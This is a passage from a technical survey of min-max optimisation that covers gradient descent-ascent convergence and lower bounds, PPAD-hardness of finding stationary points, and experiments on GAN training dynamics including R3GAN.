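Where ∂f/∂x is near zero, the first term is positive. Elsewhere, a large enough β makes the second term dominate. F is therefore strongly convex in x on the whole square and still satisfies the PŁ inequality in y, but the flow still circles. The same change makes F convex in y in places, so the convergence theorem for strongly-convex-strongly-concave problems does not apply.

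Mourrat's proof covers only continuous time, but because E is convex, the argument extends to Sim-GDA with equal steps. Each step moves along a tangent to a level curve of E, so E cannot fall while the iterates stay in the outer region. If the steps are small enough, the iterates cannot jump across that region, so they never reach the saddle. This argument does not apply to Alt-GDA.

### The necessity of a ratio of order κ²

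Ha built an attracting cycle that traps both update orders, on a problem that satisfies the PŁ inequality in y. The construction starts from

g = √2 u·a − ‖a‖²,

where the minimising player controls u and the maximising player controls a, each with two coordinates. Here Φ = ‖u‖²/2, and GDA converges because the term −‖a‖² damps the rotation. Ha gives the maximising player two more coordinates, b, and adds the term −½‖R(a, b)‖². For every a, some b makes R zero, so Φ stays the same. But along a circular path on which u, a and b turn together, R is not zero and its gradient cancels the damping. The maximising player keeps pursuing a best response without reaching it, and u circles the minimum of Φ at distance 1.

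Ha chose the remaining derivatives of R so that nearby trajectories approach this cycle. With small equal steps, Sim-GDA and Alt-GDA both stay near it, and the gradient of Φ always has length at least 1/2. The eigenvalue test does not detect the cycle, because the equilibrium, where u = 0, attracts nearby starts at every ratio. The function has no curvature in u there, but it curves strictly downwards in the maximising player's variables a and b, and the coupling between u and a makes this enough for local convergence.

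Rescaling the variables turns this cycle at r = 1 into cycles at larger ratios. Let f(x, y) = K g(x/s, y/t). Equal step sizes on g correspond to the ratio r = (t/s)² on f. Since g is linear in u, its nonzero second derivatives are mixed or purely in the maximising player's variables. After rescaling, the mixed ones are of order K/(st) and the others of order K/t². Setting K/(st) = L gives K/t² = L/√r, so the PŁ constant is of order L/√r and κ is of order √r. A problem with condition number κ can therefore have such a cycle at any ratio up to a constant times κ².

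The resulting theorem covers every ratio from 1 to cκ², for some constant c > 0 and large enough κ, and every step-size schedule that is fixed in advance and never increases. For each such ratio and schedule, there is a function of seven variables on which the squared gradient of Φ stays above a fixed multiple of LΔ at every iterate, even with exact gradients, where Δ is again the initial height of Φ above its minimum. One of the seven variables is there only to handle schedules that begin with very long steps. Φ is a strongly convex quadratic in these examples, so gradient descent with exact best responses would solve them easily. The theorem gives no numerical value for c, so we cannot use it to determine whether r = 1,000 is too small when κ = 100.

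The result is compatible with the local threshold r > κ of Li and colleagues, because Ha's cycle lies away from the equilibrium.

### Why tuning cannot rescue GDA on NC-PŁ problems

Step-size ratios r above κ² avoid the cycle but slow x down. Ha measures this slowdown using a function with a long stretch of constant slope G in x. The ascent step β cannot stay above about 8/L, because longer steps are unstable on a simple quadratic. Each descent step is r times shorter than the ascent step, so over K steps x lowers the function by at most about 8G²K/(rL). A total drop of Δ is therefore enough to sustain a constant slope G, with G² of order rLΔ/K, throughout the run. To bring the gradient down to ε, GDA needs on the order of rLΔ/ε² steps, which is κ²LΔ/ε² when r is of order κ².

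Noise adds a second cost. A single noisy ascent step displaces y, and while y recovers, x drifts away from the minimum of Φ. Measured by the sum of the ascent steps, the drift develops over a time of order κ/L, but removing it takes order r/(κL), which is r/κ² times as long. The effects of noise at successive steps accumulate. Shorter steps reduce this error but slow x on the constant slope. Even at the best compromise, the total cost is of order

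κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴,

with the factors L and Δ omitted and σ² as the noise variance.

This lower bound matches the known upper bounds for Sim-GDA and Alt-GDA on NC-PŁ problems. Smoothed-AGDA needs only κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, so better tuning of GDA with a fixed step-size ratio and a non-increasing schedule cannot remove its advantage. Ha leaves open whether schedules with increasing or negative steps could do better.

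### Strongly concave and concave problems

Ha's cycle does not carry over to NC-SC problems, because the term −½‖R‖² is not concave in y. Li and colleagues' hard quadratic shows that Sim-GDA needs r > κ here, while the global guarantees use ratios of order κ². These results leave open what happens for ratios between κ and κ². Ha's constant-slope function still applies, because it depends only on x and adding −Ly²/2 makes the problem strongly concave in y. Since r must exceed κ, Sim-GDA needs at least order κ/ε² steps in the worst case.

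The table compares these limits on GDA with limits on much wider classes of first-order methods, which use only function values and gradients. All entries assume exact gradients and omit logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Best guarantee for GDA | Proven minimum for GDA | Proven minimum for wider classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC-PŁ | κ²/ε² | κ²/ε² | κ/ε² |
| NC-SC | κ²/ε² | κ/ε² (Sim-GDA) | √κ/ε² |
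| NC-C | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

For NC-PŁ problems, a 2026 result of Pan and Li, cited by Ha, implies that the leading term of Smoothed-AGDA is the best possible. For NC-SC problems, *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* gives a method whose leading term matches the lower bound √κ/ε². That paper claims no lower bound for unrestricted first-order algorithms.

*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves the 1/ε³ lower bound for zero-respecting methods, which change a coordinate only after some gradient has been nonzero in it. With noisy gradients, its lower bound is 1/ε⁶, while the guarantee for GDA is 1/ε⁸. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Pan, Zheng and Li, 2026) extends the 1/ε³ bound to every deterministic first-order method. It also proves a lower bound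 of order ε^(−5/2) for the easier task of finding a pair at which both players' gradients are small, and gives an algorithm that attains both rates. Nobody has shown that GDA itself needs 1/ε⁶ steps with exact gradients, so the number it needs on these problems may lie anywhere between 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁶.

### PPAD and the search for a fixed point

All the lower bounds in the table are polynomial in 1/ε. When f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, the computation required can be exponential. Theorems about this case usually confine x and y to a bounded set and call a point ε-stationary if, to first order, neither player can gain more than ε by any allowed move. Such points always exist when each player has a fixed, closed, convex and bounded set of choices, because one step of Sim-GDA, followed by a move to the nearest allowed point, maps the set continuously into itself, and Brouwer's theorem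 guarantees that such a map has a fixed point.

This is a much weaker target than an equilibrium. The origin counts as a solution in the examples of Hsieh and Letcher, even though the maximising player is at a local minimum there. Finding a solution is easy with two variables, and the question is how the work grows with the number of variables.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not provide a method for finding it, and the complexity class PPAD covers search problems of this kind. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, concerns a directed graph whose nodes are all the strings of N bits. Two small circuits compute the successor and predecessor of any node, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. We are given a node at the end of one path. That path must have another end, and the task is to find it or an end of any other path. Following the path from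 the given node always works, but it may take exponentially many steps.

PPAD is the class of problems that can be efficiently translated into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be efficiently translated into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general finite game is PPAD-complete. If any PPAD-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in PPAD would have one too. Most researchers consider this unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

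### Coupled constraints

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved the first result of this kind. They look for a point at which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Let G be the largest rate at which f can change. If δ < ε/G, every point qualifies. If δ is larger but still less than √(2ε/L), such points exist but finding one is PPAD-complete. If δ is comparable to the size of the whole set, no such point may exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. For example, f = (x − y)² with x and y in [0, 1] has no solution, because the maximising player always moves to the endpoint farther from the minimising player, who then moves to the same point.

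Their hardness proof needs coupled constraints, meaning that the allowed values of y depend on x. Later work made the mechanism plain. Take any vector field F on the box and let

f(x, y) = F(x)·(y − x),

with constraints that keep y very close to x. The maximising player's gradient is F(x), and the minimising player's descent direction is F(x) plus a term proportional to y − x, which the constraints keep negligible. Both players therefore move along F together, and a stationary point of the game is a point where F has no allowed direction left to push. Finding such a point is PPAD-hard for suitable fields.

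This f is linear in y, so it is concave in y. With separate constraints, NC-C problems are solvable in time polynomial in 1/ε and the dimension d, so the hardness here comes from the coupling. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proved PPAD-hardness even for bilinear f when the two players face different constraints. GANs and standard adversarial training have no such coupling, because the discriminator's allowed weights do not depend on the generator's, and the allowed perturbations of an image do not depend on the classifier.

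### Hardness on the hypercube

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding an ε-stationary point is PPAD-hard even when the constraints don't couple x and y and every coordinate ranges freely over [0, 1].

Without the constraint, nothing keeps y close to x. If one player tries to imitate the other, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore combined two PPAD-hard problems. The first, Pure-Circuit, is to find consistent values in a logical circuit that may contain loops. The second, a linear variational inequality, is to find a point in a box where a linear field does not push in any allowed direction.

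Each node of the circuit gets its own blocks of x and y variables. A large distance between the two blocks stands for the bit 1, and a small distance for 0. Terms from later gates interfere with each node by an unknown amount, so the construction makes n copies of the node's variables and adds a different correction to each copy. The interference grows only like log n, while the corrections span a wider range, so in some copies the correction nearly cancels the interference. In those copies, a node that should carry the bit 1 does so unless x and y are close together, in which case the copy behaves like the game with coupled constraints and gives a solution to the variational inequality. Any stationary point therefore solves one of the two hard problems.

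PPAD-hardness limits running time only if PPAD has no fast algorithms. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a lower bound on queries without that assumption. Any algorithm that accesses f only through its values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even when ε shrinks only polynomially with d. The bound holds even with unlimited computation between queries, and it covers GDA, extragradient, Adam and every other method of this kind. For minimisation over the same box, projected gradient descent needs only order 1/ε² queries.

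### Quadratic polynomials

Those proofs use complicated functions, which left open whether the problem is easy for simple ones. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for quadratic f on the hypercube. The problem stays hard when f contains no squared variables, when each variable appears in at most three terms, and when the required accuracy is only inverse polynomial in d.

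They first replaced the circuit's gates with polynomial terms weighted by 1, δ and δ², which decrease rapidly, to get a cubic polynomial. The heaviest term determines the values of its variables before the lighter ones can affect them, so the variables reproduce the logic of a gate. They then replaced each cube x³ with a quadratic in x and some extra variables. At any stationary point, the derivative of this quadratic with respect to x is close to 3x², so the gradients for the original variables are nearly the same as before.

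On unconstrained quadratics, by contrast, a stationary point is the solution of a system of linear equations, which a computer can find quickly. The box makes the problem hard because each variable can be at 0, at 1 or in between, and the linear equations depend on which variables are at the boundary. The exponential query bound cannot hold for quadratics, since their gradients are linear and 2d + 1 well-chosen gradients determine f up to a constant. The hard part is computing a stationary point once f is known, so the result depends on PPAD having no fast algorithms.

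In two dimensions, searching a fine grid finds an ε-stationary point with order 1/ε² evaluations, so the problem can be hard only when ε is very small. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) treats this high-accuracy case. CLS consists of the PPAD problems that also have a quantity that improves at every step, and it includes the search for stationary points of a single loss.

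### A first-order method that seems to escape

*Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, September 2026) presents a method that finds a point where both gradients are small, using on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. The method relies on extra assumptions, so it does not contradict the exponential bound.

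It turns the game into the minimisation of

P(x, y) = f(x, y) + λ𝒢(x, y),

where 𝒢 is nonnegative and equals zero exactly when the gradient in y is zero. To compute 𝒢, the method maximises f(x, w) − (p/2)‖w − y‖² over w, with p > L so that this inner problem is strongly concave, and subtracts f(x, y) from the maximum. Both players' variables then descend P together. As P falls at every step, the method cannot cycle.

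A stationary point of P may not be a stationary point of f. To exclude such false solutions, Dong and colleagues assume that a certain set of points where P is low is bounded, and that near points where the gradient in y is zero, this gradient changes at no less than a minimum rate as y changes. The second assumption holds if the matrix of second derivatives in y is nonsingular at all those points. Each stationary y then varies smoothly with x, and f along the resulting branch is an ordinary function of x to minimise.

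Hsieh and colleagues' function violates the assumption. Its gradient in y is zero on the curve x = −c(y − y³), which folds back at y = 1/√3, where the second derivative in y is also zero. The fold is a local minimum of f along the curve, so with a large λ, descent on P can settle near it. But the gradient in x there is about 0.58, so the fold is not a stationary point of the game.

The bound on the number of steps also depends on how close the problem comes to such a fold. It grows at least like (L/μ₀)³/ε², where μ₀ is the smallest absolute curvature in y at the relevant points. If the hard instances could be expressed in this framework with all constants polynomial in d, the method would solve them with polynomially many queries, which the May 2026 theorem rules out. The hypercube also falls outside the constrained case that Dong and colleagues treat, because that case requires a strongly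 convex constraint function.

The method's output may also be a poor solution, because y can be a local minimum or a saddle point for the maximising player. In a small regression example from the same paper, f = 0 at the stationary point (0, 0), but the maximising player could raise it to 12.5 by choosing another y.

Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization*, look for stationary points of Φ instead, so y must be close to a best response. They assume a generalised PŁ inequality in y, but only where f is close to its maximum over y. Their method starts each search for y from the previous solution so that it can stay in this region as x changes. Dong and colleagues point out that guarantees of this type need a nearly optimal initial y, and finding one can be a hard nonconcave problem.

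## Experiments on trained networks

Hsieh and Letcher left open whether real GANs contain cycles like the ones they constructed. Experiments on trained networks bear on that question, but they rarely test a theorem directly, because nobody knows the condition number of a GAN or where its equilibria lie. Researchers instead track the loss, the quality of the generated images and sometimes the eigenvalues of the Jacobian.

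### Step-size ratios

Li and colleagues ran their random quadratics with L = 100 and μ = 1, varying α while keeping β at 1/(2L) = 0.005. Their four ratios included 2κ = 200, which their local theory favours, and 200κ = 20,000, which equals 2κ² and so is of the order used in the global proofs.

At r = 20,000, f rose for about 1,000 steps before it fell. At first x barely moves, so f rises as y climbs towards its best response to an almost fixed x. x descends Φ only after that, with y following. The timing fits the step size, since with β = 0.005 and μ = 1 the slowest component of y needs about 920 steps to lose 99% of its error. At r = 200, the two variables converged together without f rising first. An early rise in the loss therefore does not necessarily mean that the run is diverging.

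The ratios behaved similarly after Li and colleagues added a non-quadratic function of x. The test was mild because the added function is convex and leaves the maximising player's problem unchanged.

Li and colleagues then trained WGAN-GP on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The original recipe uses Adam, with steps of 0.0001 for both players and several discriminator updates per generator update. They instead used plain simultaneous updates on random batches, with one update per player. They kept the discriminator's step at 0.001 and set the generator's to 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001, so r was 1, 10 or 100. Equal steps converged fastest and gave the best images on both data sets. Larger ratios slowed convergence and produced worse generators. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 with DCGAN, a small convolutional network.

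They mainly measured the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data, which they identify with Φ. A GAN's own discriminator usually estimates this distance, and the estimate is too low when the discriminator lags behind. This could make equal steps look better than they are, but FID, which does not depend on the discriminator, gave the same ranking on CIFAR-10.

These runs do not isolate the effect of the ratio, because r and α changed together. At r = 100 the generator needs 100 times as many steps to move the same distance, so its loss may look flat while its parameters are still changing slowly. Raising β with α fixed would separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues did not vary β in the GAN runs. They also did not test any ratio below 1.

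The success of equal step sizes suggests that a practitioner may do much worse by following the worst-case advice to use a step-size ratio of order κ². If the discriminator's problem has flat directions, as it probably does in a large network, κ is infinite and the advice is impossible to follow.

### Alternating and optimistic updates

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested on GANs whether alternation keeps the advantage that it has on quadratics. They trained a DCGAN with the WGAN-GP loss on CIFAR-10, and a residual network of about 85 layers, counting both players, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The optimisers were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here means GDA on random batches, and AMSGrad, a variant of Adam. Neither used momentum. Both players always had the same step size, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues tuned separately for each method:

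| Network and data | Optimiser | Best step, simultaneous | Best step, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | AMSGrad | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | AMSGrad | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Residual network, SVHN | SGD | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Residual network, SVHN | AMSGrad | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

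Alternating updates reached a given FID in fewer iterations in every setting. They also ended at a lower FID with SGD on the DCGAN, but the final scores were similar with AMSGrad.

Part of the speedup probably comes from longer steps, as it does on x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2. The best step size for alternating updates was usually two to five times the best for simultaneous updates, but the search grid was coarse and most of these differences were only one grid position. Longer steps cannot explain all of the speedup, because alternation also did better with AMSGrad on the DCGAN, where both methods had the same best step size.

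Adding optimism, which extrapolates from the last two gradients, sped up simultaneous training but made little difference to alternating training. This matches the local theory for SC-SC problems, where Alt-GDA and the optimistic method both need on the order of κ iterations. On the CIFAR-10 residual network, the best step size for simultaneous training was the same with and without optimism, so the speedup there did not come from a larger step size.

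The agreement with theory is only qualitative. The residual networks used a loss in which the two players optimise different functions, so the min-max theorems do not apply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tuned all settings with one random seed and found that the best settings could differ with other seeds, although the best curves looked similar. A flat FID curve shows only that image quality has stopped changing, and the weights may still be moving.

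### Rotation in trained GANs

*A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) examines how the weights behave by stacking the gradients of the two players' losses into one vector field and calculating the eigenvalues of its Jacobian at the end of training. In this convention, stable points have eigenvalues with positive real parts, and large imaginary parts mean strong rotation.

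The Jacobian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, too many to store. But automatic differentiation can multiply the Jacobian by any vector without building the matrix, and an iterative solver can find the eigenvalues of largest magnitude from these products alone.

Their other measurement, the path-angle, needs no second derivatives. It uses a straight line in weight space that runs from the initial weights to the final ones and a little further. At each point on the line, the path-angle is the cosine of the angle between the line and the direction in which a gradient step would move the weights. If training is purely attracted to an equilibrium near the end of the line, the cosine is close to 1 before that point and −1 after it. Under pure rotation, the step is at right angles to the line almost everywhere, so the cosine is close to 0. But the final weights are never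 exactly at the equilibrium, so the line passes slightly to one side of it. There the rotation runs parallel to the line, and the cosine has a brief bump.

Berard and colleagues trained GANs on a mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They used WGAN-GP and the original GAN with the modified generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended. The bump appeared in every case, usually with the sign change that indicates attraction, and the Jacobians had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. Rotation therefore occurs in trained networks as well as in toy models such as the Dirac-GAN.

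With the original GAN loss, the complex eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis, so Sim-GDA must take short steps, whereas with WGAN-GP they spread to the right of the axis, which allows longer steps. This may help explain why Li and colleagues could train WGAN-GP with plain simultaneous updates. Their success also shows that the Dirac-GAN is a limited guide to trained networks, because WGAN-GP does not converge on that model.

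The experiment closest to the theory of plain gradient updates was on the Gaussian mixture. Berard and colleagues used all 10,000 data points at every step, so there was no batch noise. Extragradient brought the gradient close to zero. With ordinary gradient updates on the standard GAN loss, the gradient's norm kept fluctuating widely and training did not appear to converge, which Berard and colleagues suspected was due to rotation.

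### Where training ends

For the image data, Berard and colleagues mainly report runs with ExtraAdam, which combines extragradient with Adam. They classed most end points as stable because the gradients there were small and the calculated eigenvalues had positive real parts. However, one end point had eigenvalues with negative real parts but performed about as well as a stable one, and ordinary Adam also reached an unstable point on CIFAR-10.

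None of the end points was a local Nash equilibrium. At each one, the generator's matrix of second derivatives had clearly negative eigenvalues, so the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss. The generators still produced good images, and Berard and colleagues question whether GAN training needs to reach a Nash equilibrium.

They illustrate how such a point can be stable with a game in which the generator has two parameters and the discriminator one. At the stationary point, the generator's loss curves downwards in one direction, so the generator could lower its loss by moving that way if the discriminator stayed fixed. But the discriminator's updates turn the saddle, so the downhill direction becomes uphill. The eigenvalues are about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i, and the point is stable because all of them have positive real parts. A ball can stay on a physical saddle for the same reason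 if the saddle spins fast enough, and ion traps use an electric version of this effect.

The generator can be at a saddle point in a Stackelberg equilibrium. But when the original GAN was trained on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was also at a saddle point, so it was not at a local best response and the networks were not at a Stackelberg equilibrium either.

The evidence against Nash equilibria is stronger than the evidence for stability. One clearly negative eigenvalue of a player's second-derivative matrix rules out a local Nash equilibrium. Proving stability would require the sign of the real part of every eigenvalue of the game's Jacobian, but the solver returned only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude. It could miss an eigenvalue of −0.001, which would make the point unstable.

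The spectra are also local, since each describes one set of weights, and they were estimated on a subset of the data. Tsilivis and Kempe, by contrast, followed the kernels of adversarially trained classifiers through training. Berard and colleagues chose end points by performance, so these may not represent where a typical run stops. The Jacobian is that of the plain gradient field, not of the ExtraAdam updates that produced the weights. Adam rescales every parameter's step, so even the step-size ratio has no simple counterpart. For the original GAN on MNIST, the nominal steps were 0.0002 for the generator and 0.00005 for the discriminator, or r = 1/4.

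### R3GAN: a loss with a local convergence proof

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, used local theory to choose a loss, then built an image generator called R3GAN around it. The loss scores real and generated samples in pairs, an idea from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*:

min over G, max over D, of E[f(D(G(z)) − D(u))], with f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

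In an ordinary GAN, the generator can do well by moving all its samples just across a single boundary between real and generated data, even if the samples all look alike. The paired loss compares each generated sample with a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real sample. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, this loss has no local minima in which the generator misses part of the data. However, GDA may not follow a downhill path even when one exists.

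Pairing alone does not stop the cycling. On the Dirac-GAN, the paired loss f(ψθ) differs from the ordinary loss only by a constant, so GDA follows the same circles. Huang and colleagues add the R1 and R2 penalties on the discriminator's slope at real and generated samples, which provide the same damping as before.

They then extend the local convergence theorem of Mescheder and colleagues to the paired loss. The main change is that the equilibrium discriminator may equal any constant on the data, not just zero, because the loss depends only on differences in its output. The theorem holds with R1, R2 or both.

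In practice the choice of penalty decided whether training worked at all. Huang and colleagues trained a small residual network on StackedMNIST, in which each image combines three digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows how many of them the generator produced:

| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | diverged | 693 |
| Paired | diverged | 1,000 |

With R1 alone, training diverged early, and changing the penalty's weight γ between 0.1 and 100 did not prevent this with the paired loss. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated samples. Huang and colleagues attribute this to generated samples lying far from the real ones early in training, so that penalizing the gradient at real samples does little to control it elsewhere. Near the equilibrium, the two sets of samples coincide and either penalty is enough.

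The theorem gives the same local convergence guarantee for R1 alone and for both penalties, but training diverged with R1 alone and went well with both. This clearly shows the gap between local and global convergence. The failure also depends on the network and data. A stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2019, trained stably with R1 alone on photographs of faces.

### What improved the images

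Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2 and changed it in stages, training each version on 5 million real face images at 256 × 256 pixels, counting repeats:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without its special features and training tricks | 12.46 |
| With the paired loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| With a modern residual architecture | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

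The new loss lowered FID by 0.8 and the new architecture by a further 4.6. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the architectural changes possible. These stages cannot test that claim because none combines the final architecture with the old loss.

With longer training and tuned settings, the final version of R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On CIFAR-10 it reached 1.96. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels it scored 2.09, slightly better than EDM's 2.23. EDM is a diffusion model that needs 79 network evaluations per image, while R3GAN needs one. StyleGAN-XL scored 1.52 on the same dataset, but its discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet, which can lower FID without making the images look correspondingly better to people.

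R3GAN's full training procedure differs from the one in the theorem, which covers plain gradient updates with small steps. R3GAN uses Adam with momentum turned off, because Huang and colleagues found that momentum often causes training to fail. During an initial phase, the learning rate, γ and Adam's β₂ all change on a schedule, so the update rule would change over time even on a quadratic. Training also went badly with one 16-bit number format but ran normally with another that covers a wider range of magnitudes.

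### Weight averaging can hide a cycle

R3GAN, like most recent GANs, also keeps an exponential moving average of the generator's weights and uses the averaged network to produce images. After each training step, the average moves a small fraction of the way towards the current weights. The averaged network can produce good images even if the weights themselves never converge.

Averaging the weights can hide a cycle. When Alt-GDA runs on f = xy with both step sizes at 0.1, the point circles the origin forever, turning by about 0.1 radians per step. An average that moves 0.1% of the way towards the current point at each step ends up about 100 times closer to the origin than the point itself, so someone who evaluated only the average would conclude that the method had almost converged. Averaging isn't guaranteed to bring a neural network close to a solution in this way, but a low FID for an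 averaged generator still cannot rule out a cycle in the underlying weights. Measuring the gradient or the movement of the unaveraged weights would test convergence more directly.

R3GAN relies on a special initialisation to keep its activations from growing out of control, which sets the last layer of each residual block to zero and shrinks the others. Later users have sometimes treated R3GAN's stability as settled. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), which uses R3GAN to generate embryo images, wrongly credits the loss with removing the need for weight-initialisation tricks.

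Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on large-scale text-to-image generation. Larger networks and more varied data could change both the spectrum near an equilibrium and the region from which training reaches it, so stable runs on faces and small images are weak evidence that training would be stable at that scale.
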